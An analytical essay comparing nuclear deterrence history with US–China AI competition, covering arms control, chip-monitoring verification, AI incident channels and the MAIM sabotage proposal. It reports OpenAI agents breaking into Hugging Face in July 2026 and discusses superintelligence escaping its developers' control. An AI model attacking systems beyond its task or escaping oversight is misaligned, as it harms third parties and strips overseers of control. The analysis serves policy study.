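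All this evidence concerns attacks that governments made or planned, so it covers only programmes that the threat of attack had not stopped. A state that never began a programme because it feared being bombed would leave little trace, which means the record probably understates how well such threats deter. It does show how determined states adapt to them. Fuhrmann and Kreps suggest that Iran learned from the raids on Iraq and Syria to spread out its facilities, and Iran built the enrichment plant at Fordow inside a mountain.

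## What did treaties, direct communication and the norm against use contribute?

Governments have also tried to restrain nuclear rivals by agreement, starting when only one state had the bomb. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage everything that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect every country for secret work. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working, and no government could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment.

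The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with states banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks within three months, then working out the controls. It also insisted on keeping its veto. Each order left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own work while the United States was still armed. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union had a bomb project, which it did. This is the same commitment problem that can make preventive war look attractive. Better drafting might not have produced an agreement, since Soviet scientists started up their first reactor that December and Stalin was unlikely to stop them.

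### The hotline

During the Cuban crisis, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and translate one of Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to connect Washington and Moscow by teleprinter. They preferred written messages to voice calls because writing gave translators time and left less room for misunderstanding.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet leaders would not mistake them for an American intervention. In Ellsberg's terms, he was trying to keep down the Soviet estimate of q, the chance that an attack was coming.

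A direct line helps only if the other side answers and believes what it hears. When the Soviet premier tried to telephone Mao during the border fighting of March 1969, the Chinese operator refused to connect him. There can also be too little time to use the line. Officers had only minutes to judge the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, and they did so without asking the other side.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

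In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was a bargain meant to prevent this. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

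Nine states have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 pairs. Twenty-five would make 300, so if the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented even part of that growth, it prevented many possible disputes between nuclear states. The size of its effect is uncertain because the United States also discouraged countries from building weapons. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret work. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, North Korea left, and Iraq ran a secret programme while it was a member. The treaty also doesn't directly stop existing nuclear states from attacking each other.

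### Why limit defences?

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union in May 1972. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. It did not limit the warheads on each missile, and both sides later added many more. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each side to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors each. A later protocol cut this to one site.

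A missile defence helps an attacker more than a victim. In an invented example, each side has 1,000 warheads, a first strike would destroy 900 of the other side's, and each interceptor stops one warhead. The last column uses Ellsberg's simple threshold, which is the damage from striking first divided by the damage from being struck first.

| Interceptors | Warheads that land if the rival strikes first | Warheads that land if the rival retaliates | Chance of attack that would justify striking first |
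|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 50 | 950 | 50 | about 5% |
| 80 | 920 | 20 | about 2% |
| 100 | 900 | 0 | 0% |

A hundred interceptors stop a tenth of a full attack but all of a weakened retaliation. They are therefore much more valuable to a government that strikes first than to one that waits, and its rival knows this. The rival can restore its deterrent by building more warheads, but both sides will then have spent a great deal to return to their original positions. If 900 of the rival's warheads would survive a first strike, the same interceptors lower the threshold only from 90 to about 89 per cent, so defences do the most harm when the rival's arsenal is small or vulnerable.

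People took some time to accept the argument. When McNamara put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. Five years later his government signed the treaty. The United States withdrew in 2002, and no nuclear war has followed, but this is a weak test of the argument because American defences are still far too small to stop a large Russian attack.

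### Checking that the other side complies

SALT I relied on satellites to check compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its missiles from them. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside each missile, which was one reason the agreement limited launchers.

On-site inspection came much later. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to conceal their design.

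The two countries paused these inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, ending the last legal limits on the two largest arsenals. President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, but as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains, China has little reason to accept limits when its arsenal is much smaller.

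The three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that these were the first arms control talks between leaders since the treaty lapsed. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised dialogues on nuclear risks, but they announced no limits. Xi Jinping also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers. No war has followed in the nine months without a treaty, but that is too short a time to show whether the limits mattered.

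### The nuclear taboo

Some nuclear restraint is hard to explain by treaties or fear of retaliation. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald examined why the United States did not use nuclear weapons again after 1945, even against opponents who could not retaliate with their own. She argues that officials came to see using them as something a civilised country does not do, partly under pressure from a worldwide movement against the weapons.

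Her evidence comes from records of what officials said in private. In 1945 officials hardly questioned whether to use the bomb. By March 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. Their wish to be rid of it is good evidence that it existed. In Vietnam the United States accepted defeat without using nuclear weapons, and before the 1991 Gulf War senior officials gave them little serious consideration.

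Korea and Vietnam are imperfect tests of the norm against use, because American leaders also feared that the Soviet Union or China would enter a wider war. Scientists who advised the Pentagon also concluded in the 1960s that nuclear weapons would achieve little against scattered troops in Vietnam's forests. The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers to call non-use a "tradition", which leaders keep up because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and set a dangerous precedent. Such a tradition might be weaker than a taboo, which should survive even when breaking it looks useful.

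Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the difference on the American public in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). People read an invented news story in which the United States could attack an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria with conventional or nuclear weapons. The researchers randomly varied the chances of success and kept the expected civilian deaths the same. About 19 per cent of people preferred the nuclear option when both options had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the laboratory, and just over half preferred it when the conventional option had only a 45 per cent chance.

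Sagan and Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). They gave each participant one version of a story in which an American invasion of Iran has stalled and another 20,000 American soldiers would die finishing it. The alternative is to bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender.

| Alternative to continuing the invasion | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred the bombing |
|---|---|---|
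| Nuclear bomb | 100,000 | about 56% |
| Nuclear bomb | 2 million | about 48% |
| Conventional bombing | 100,000 | about 67% |

When both attacks caused the same number of deaths, support for the nuclear attack was about 11 percentage points lower than for the conventional one. This suggests some aversion to nuclear weapons in particular, but far too little to be a taboo among the public.

These experiments weaken the idea that public disgust would stop a president who wanted to use the bomb. They do not refute Tannenwald's account of officials, who must live with the consequences and hear from allies and lawyers before they decide. The norm may still have some force internationally. In November 2022, when Western governments feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, Xi publicly opposed any such threat or use. Russia depended on China by then, so his opposition gave Moscow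 a practical reason to respect the norm, whatever Russian leaders thought of it.

### Did agreements create stability or follow it?

The order of events suggests that vulnerability came before the treaties and the hotline. The superpowers had no arms control treaty during the Cuban crisis, and the crisis persuaded them to set up the hotline. The SALT talks opened in late 1969, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. The ABM Treaty then formalised a vulnerability that neither side could easily escape, because the missile defences of the time did not work well. Many American politicians doubted that they were worth building. In 1969 the Senate approved a new system only with the vice president's casting vote, so Congress might have stopped it even without a treaty.

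Agreements could still have made an existing balance safer. Limits on defences gave each side reason to expect its deterrent to keep working, and inspections replaced some guesswork about the other's forces with counts. The world's stock of warheads has also fallen from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, which would make some wars less destructive. But most of that reduction came as the Cold War was ending, when the two sides had less reason to fight. The treaties probably encouraged some restraint, but the long peace is poor evidence that rivals can reach stability through negotiation before both are vulnerable.

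### The American and Chinese talks on AI

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's team included political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before the new dialogue, and reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration.

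Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again. At their Washington summit in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House calls this a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese State Council calls it an "AI" dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues from a Chinese perspective for practical cooperation alongside competition.

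In mid-November the U.S. and Chinese governments were still developing the incident channel and also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country.

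The 1963 hotline was simpler than one for AI incidents would be, because each government knew what its own forces were doing. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, Washington would have had nothing useful to tell Beijing for a week, and Beijing might have drawn its own conclusions.

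After the Shenzhen meetings, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a further understanding that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so it is unclear which operations are major or what counts as involvement. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because a commander who studies a machine's recommendation and one who approves it in two seconds under pressure would both satisfy the wording. In the same week, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips.

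### Verifying how rivals use AI chips

A treaty that limited the training of AI models would need an equivalent of counting missile silos. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposes monitoring the chips used for training. Governments would track advanced chips from the factory onwards. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep enough records to prove how the snapshot was produced. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check the records.

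Sampling works well against large projects. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 10,000 is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If the run needs only 1,000 chips, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. Better algorithms would therefore make cheating easier to hide, because a run would need fewer chips. Sampling registered chips also cannot reveal a data centre full of smuggled ones.

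*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests adding other methods, such as monitoring devices attached to the chips and whistleblower programmes, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. Many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Inspectors would also need to check a model without learning enough to copy it, much as the covers used under New START hid warhead designs.

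### The case for an AI détente

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) wants the United States and China to go well beyond an incident channel. He compares the American lead in AI to the nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 and fears that China may act before the lead grows, most likely by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, where one company makes most of the world's best chips. He proposes that the two countries use their shared dominance to stop the spread of models as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that was 27 years old.

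He knows that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up. He thinks China should be more willing to talk because it is behind and could suffer an American cyberattack. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable when it rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946. China, which is now behind in nuclear weapons, refuses limits until the United States and Russia make large cuts. A government in that position may well see a freeze as a promise to stay behind. The United States does not look eager to negotiate either, since the White House's stated aim is global AI dominance.

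A treaty may also take too long to negotiate. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others will match Mythos within six to 18 months. The SALT I negotiations took two and a half years, and at that pace a treaty would arrive after the models it was meant to contain had spread.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, doubt that such a regime could work. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which depends on controlling something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere, such as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but smugglers already move them, China is learning to make its own, and better algorithms can partly replace them. AI also has so many ordinary uses that businesses everywhere will want it, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it. Even a crude bomb transforms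 a state's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually, so there is no obvious point at which to ban it.

These are strong objections to a treaty that would keep today's AI out of most countries' hands. They are much weaker against an incident channel, which does not require controlling chips. They are also weaker against a limit on the few largest training runs, because only a handful of companies can afford those and their data centres are hard to hide. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that superintelligence, if anyone can build it, might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons.

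They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common safety standards for a technology that everyone uses. That model suits accident prevention, since no airline or government gains from a crash, but it is less suited to a race in which each government thinks it might win by skipping precautions.

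## Do rival AGI controllers have what nuclear deterrence needs?

The superpowers reached their main arms agreements after each had become able to destroy the other. Rival AGI controllers might restrain each other in a similar way, with or without a treaty, if each could do the other enough harm. *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks* (Baum, de Neufville and colleagues, 2022) draws on nuclear weapons, biotechnology, global warming and asteroids. Hatz takes from this chapter the idea of threatening to retaliate for attacks on AI infrastructure. Such a threat would have to meet roughly the same conditions as a nuclear one.

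| Condition | Nuclear rivals | AGI controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Damage the rival cannot prevent | Warheads on cities | Cyberattacks and sabotage for now, but better AI may also improve defence |
| A response that survives the first move | Submarines, mobile missiles | Copies of a model survive easily, the chips to run it may not |
| Capabilities each can observe | Tests, silos, submarines | Data centres, but not algorithms or unreleased models |
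| Attacks that can be attributed | Usually, for missiles | Bombing yes, hacking and sabotage often not |
| Time to react | Minutes in an attack, years in an arms race | Perhaps seconds in an attack, weeks or months in a race |
| A point beyond which more adds little | Enough surviving warheads to ruin the rival | None that anyone has identified |

### Hitting back after losing the data centres

A trained model is a set of files, so a copy on disks in a bunker would survive almost any attack. But running it on a large scale takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide. Suppose a controller has ten large data centres, and its power to retaliate depends on how many still work. If a surprise attack would disable eight of them, then under Ellsberg's simple formula its rival has a reason to strike first once the rival puts the chance of being attacked above 20 per cent.

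Governments could reduce this danger much as they did by moving missiles onto submarines. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, because he thinks guaranteed retaliation was what kept the nuclear peace. He also doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit hundreds, though, if a few sites held most of the best chips.

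A controller could retaliate from outside its data centres by breaking into its rival's power grid in advance and leaving hidden software there, ready to cause blackouts. The threat deters only if the rival knows about it, but a rival that knows can search for the software and remove it. Unlike having a fleet of submarines, having access to a power grid is hard to prove without helping the rival to cut off that access.

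### What each side can see

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains differing views on how much rivals could learn about each other's AI. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, is more hopeful, because outsiders can estimate how much computing power a rival has. Large data centres are expensive and use a lot of electricity, and few companies can make the chips. He accepts that this does not reveal what the chips are doing, who really controls them, or how good the rival's algorithms are.

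Released models are easier to judge than unreleased ones, since anyone can test them. DeepSeek presented its V4 model as roughly equal to current American models, but The Decoder reports that the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found it closer to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, and guesses that this hides about two months of the American lead.

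Some attacks are harder to attribute than others. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, observes that everyone would notice a large air strike on a data centre, whereas hacking, sabotage or assassination could remain covert. Threats of retaliation are therefore least useful against covert attacks, which a cautious rival would be most likely to choose. Even an honest controller may not know what its own systems have done. OpenAI, for example, took a week to work out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

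Rival AGI controllers could have less time to react than nuclear rivals did. Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to each other and do serious harm before any human understands what is happening. He also thinks one side's position could change within weeks or months. The Cold War rivals had years to develop the idea of mutual assured destruction, set up military contacts and learn what frightened the other side.

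### Is there a point where more AI stops mattering?

An invented example illustrates Oppenheimer's point that extra bombs eventually add very little. If each surviving warhead destroyed 1 per cent of whatever was still standing, a thousand would destroy 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996 per cent, of the country. A second thousand could add at most the remaining 0.004 per cent, so a state with one thousand survivable warheads can deter a state with two thousand.

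The harm AI can do has a similar ceiling. If the weaker of two AI controllers could already ruin the stronger one, it would hardly matter that the stronger one could do even worse in return. A better AI would matter if it let its owner escape the harm. An extra thousand warheads don't help a country survive retaliation from submarines it can't find, but a more capable AI might help it find them or block the attack.

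Software is the clearest example. Suppose the weaker side knows 100 flaws in the systems that run its rival's power grid. If the rival's AI finds and repairs 90 per cent of them, ten remain, and a better model that repairs 99 per cent leaves only one. Each improvement removes some of the weaker side's ability to respond, so the stronger side has a reason to keep improving its AI, and the weaker side has a reason to act before it loses that ability. This is a more specific version of Klyman and Piliero's claim that the advantages of AI do not plateau.

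Some kinds of retaliation, most obviously nuclear missiles, may be too simple or too numerous for any AI to stop, in which case a plateau would exist. For retaliation by AI alone, nobody has shown where the plateau would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that hardware and algorithms will probably keep improving, so even a balance that deterred both sides today would likely be temporary.

### The case for slow and uneven gains

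Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the other. He therefore thinks the fear of a sudden, decisive lead is misplaced. He is responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposed MAIM and compared a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

He also expects uneven gains. AI might become superhuman at some tasks while making much less difference to biology or strategic decisions, where causes interact and chance plays a large part. He thinks many advantages would take years to become useful, because scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories would still have to make things. A rival that fell behind in one field might keep up in another. He cites reports that Chinese experts, for now, see the competition as gradual and do not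 see a moment of strategic defeat approaching.

Gradual gains would give the weaker side time to respond, which satisfies one of the conditions in the table, but they would not create a plateau. A lead that grows slightly every month can still become decisive, and the losing side may see this coming, which was the danger in Fearon's account of preventive war. Uneven progress is also less reassuring if the fields that advance first are the ones important to deterrence. Finding and repairing software flaws needs no laboratory or factory, so a gain in AI could affect cyberattack and cyberdefence long before it affected tanks.

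Mazarr admits that perceptions matter as much as reality. A government that believed its rival was about to make a sudden leap might attack, even if Mazarr is right that such a leap is impossible.

### Can anyone build superintelligence without using it?

Mutual assured destruction depends on states being able to keep nuclear bombs for decades without detonating them. Some critics of the nuclear analogy object that superintelligence would leave no such gap between building and use. They argue that developers have to run it to find out whether it works, and once it is running it can start improving itself, attacking computers or escaping their control. If building it and using it are the same act, a rival would find out too late to deter its use.

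An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the first-mover advantage replaces the stalemate of mutually assured destruction with a race, in which each side has an incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival can. In its account, each side fears coming second more than it fears the technology, even though both know it might kill everyone.

The usual reply is that a trained model is not yet a military advantage. Armies first have to buy equipment and change their plans, and officers have to trust the system enough to use it. Brundage expects very fast progress in AI but thinks procurement rules and caution about giving up human control may slow its adoption for national security. During the delay, a rival could see what was happening, build its own system, or threaten to respond by other means.

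This reply works well for factories, drones and missile defences, but badly for research, because a developer can use a new model to help build the next one as soon as training ends. Possession without use is therefore possible only for applications that need more than a computer. The reply also doesn't address accidents, since a system that escapes its developer's control could do harm before any army adopts it.

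The conclusion that both sides must race also needs an extra assumption. In an invented example, winning is worth 1, losing −1, a catastrophe that kills everyone −9, and nobody building superintelligence 0. If the chance of catastrophe is p, building it while the rival holds back is worth (1 − p) − 9p, or 1 − 10p. At a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe that is −4, so a rational government would rather hold back if its rival did too. But if the rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −5 and joining with an even chance of winning is worth −4.5, so the government would join a race that is terrible for both. The governments race because neither can be sure the other will hold back, the problem Schelling described as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Verification could help, but it could do little if both thought the risk was below 10 per cent, because each would then prefer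 to build even if the other held back.

### What a short lead is worth

The danger of a small lead depends on whether AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one developer is four months ahead of another when its models become able to do most of the research, and its progress then becomes ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same point four months later, the leader has made another 40 months of progress at today's pace. Without the acceleration, it would have made four months of progress.

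More generally, the head start is the lead multiplied by the acceleration. The table gives it in months of progress at today's pace.

| Lead when acceleration begins | No acceleration | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 months | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| 7 months | 7 | 14 | 70 |
| 13 months | 13 | 26 | 130 |

Forty months is a large gap in AI development. Rivals that far apart would differ about as much as the best models of November 2026 differ from GPT-4, the best model available in July 2023.

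If the follower accelerates equally fast when it reaches the same point, it will stay four calendar months behind at every later stage. People might still say it is four months behind even though the difference in what the two systems can do has become ten times larger. A follower with fewer chips may also accelerate less, since automated researchers need chips both to run on and for their experiments.

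A tenfold acceleration is a demanding assumption, because AI would have to speed up more than nine-tenths of the research work, including any waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes a share f of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/k) times faster. Making half of the work ten times faster therefore speeds up the whole by a factor of only about 1.8. Without a much larger speedup, a short lead gives roughly the same advantage as it does now.

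### How far ahead are the leaders?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index, found an average gap of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range from four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that it could widen to nine months. The United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, and American developers have made it harder to train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.

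Other reports describe the two countries as almost level. According to Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), the gap "has effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent in October.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in score can take months to make up. In Epoch's index for December 2025, the best American model scored 154.0 and the best Chinese one 145.3, a difference of less than 6 per cent. The percentage also depends on the scale, and on a different index, quoted by Tom's Hardware, the scores in November 2026 were 65 and 47. Months are a better measure for comparing rivals in a race, but most estimates in months probably rely on Epoch's data and so do not confirm each other.

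American companies are much closer to one another. In the December 2025 figures, Google's best model scored 154.0, OpenAI's 152.0 and Anthropic's 149.9, with overlapping margins of error. A separate Epoch AI comparison found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months in 2026. At that rate, the 4-point gap between Google and Anthropic amounted to about two months.

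China's position also depends on being able to copy American models. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation seems to cut that lead roughly in half, though the evidence is scarce. If an American company kept its best models private while using them to speed up its research, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the seven-month figure in the table might be too low.

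Nobody seems to know how large a lead would make the United States feel safe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that a slowdown in democracies will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, and none had a clear answer. She thinks people are anxious about China because of its electricity supply, talent and data, which she argues matter less at the frontier than its shortage of chips. A government that underestimates its own lead may race when it has time to be careful, and this may make its rival more afraid.

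### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI certainly does some AI research, but how much faster it has made that research is much less clear. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". He is well placed to know, but his company sells these systems, and "starting" could mean that research is 20 per cent faster or twice as fast.

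People can badly misjudge how AI tools affect their productivity. In a randomised trial in early 2025, the research group METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and allowed AI tools on about half of them. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Models have improved so much since then that the result is no guide to the tools of late 2026, but it is still a reason to distrust estimates based on how productive researchers feel.

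Faster model progress does not prove that AI systems are speeding up AI research either. The best score in Epoch AI's index rose by about 4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then by about 24 points in the following 17 months. The early scores are uncertain by several points, but progress clearly sped up. Developers were also spending far more and had found new ways to train models to reason, which could explain the change on their own.

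ChinaTalk points out that AI research is mostly software work, and that programming is where Chinese developers appear to have copied most and come closest to the Americans. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges it had traced to Chinese distillation came from one company, MiniMax, which had concentrated on coding. If coding ability sets off an acceleration in AI research, the follower may reach that point sooner than its overall score suggests.

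### A long uncertain period or a fast race

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, and Brundage disagree about whether speed would make rivals safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is the period before AGI arrives, when each side suspects the other is close but cannot tell how close. Governments in that position tend to assume the worst, and the longer the uncertainty lasts, the more chances they have to make a mistake. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, which included crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster and more open race would shorten the uncertainty, and she hopes AGI could then help leaders foresee how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

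The Cold War comparison only partly supports Kreps. Kennedy did not know how many Soviet troops were in Cuba, which fits her argument. But the superpowers became safer by spending years building forces that could survive an attack, then setting up a hotline and negotiating limits, rather than by finishing an arms race quickly. Kreps also assumes that governments and competing companies can see test results and the scale of each other's computing. She concedes that a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and a faster race would presumably increase that disadvantage.

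Brundage argues that competition makes developers cut corners on safety and security. He notes that the three companies he considers leaders, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if others do. In 2023 companies sometimes held new models back for months, but by 2025 outside experts typically had only days or weeks to test them. The trend since then is less clear, because ChinaTalk finds that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep models internal for months again. The extra time makes the public safer only if the companies spend it on testing and don't use the models carelessly themselves.

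Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about dates. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so she has a long, uncertain period to worry about. Brundage predicted that computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He also expected AI to be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, which was too early.

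Faster AI research would also make uncertainty more dangerous. If research were ten times faster than it is today, a government that misjudged its rival's position by two months would be wrong by 20 months of progress at today's pace, and it would have much less time to discover the mistake before deciding whether to attack.

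## Can threats of sabotage keep AI rivals in balance?

A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate might try to stop its rival's AI project before that happened. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang think this temptation can become a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that the conditions for it already exist.

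### Why a rival would want to intervene

Suppose one country is close to building superintelligence. If it keeps control of the system, it may gain weapons that let it dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the system may endanger everyone, including the country's allies. Other states have reason to stop the project either way, so they don't need to know which outcome is more likely.

A third possibility is that the country keeps control but gains no decisive lead. The case for intervening is then much weaker, so the argument works only if rivals think a decisive lead or a loss of control is fairly likely. These two dangers also call for different responses. A government doesn't want to lose control of its own AI, so it might stop if shown good evidence that a system is unsafe. It would probably hurry if the evidence showed that the system was about to give it a decisive lead.

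Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that governments in a race would be careful enough. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more rather than fall behind. Countries with no hope of winning would bear that risk too.

States would have a range of possible responses, escalating from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The three authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

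They also think a large project could not protect itself. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. The underground data centre would be hard to cool and harder to expand, and insiders and hackers could still damage it. Rivals would also have years to interfere with construction. These difficulties apply mainly to a single huge site, and the policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that advances in distributed computing might let a country spread a project over many places.

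*Superintelligence Strategy* includes several measures to keep sabotage from turning into war. States would tell each other which projects they considered dangerous and how they might respond. They would build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed in the ABM Treaty to limit missile defences. They would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which might ignore threats. Inspections would help to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, so that no human inspector would learn its secrets. The authors don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They want it to give states time and a reason to agree on verification.

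### Acting before the danger arrives

MAD deters by the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before the danger arrives.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress towards dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the rival can use its advantage |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |
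| What has to survive | Weapons for retaliation | The means of sabotage |

Mazarr says MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD" because it relies on the constant threat of a first strike to keep order.

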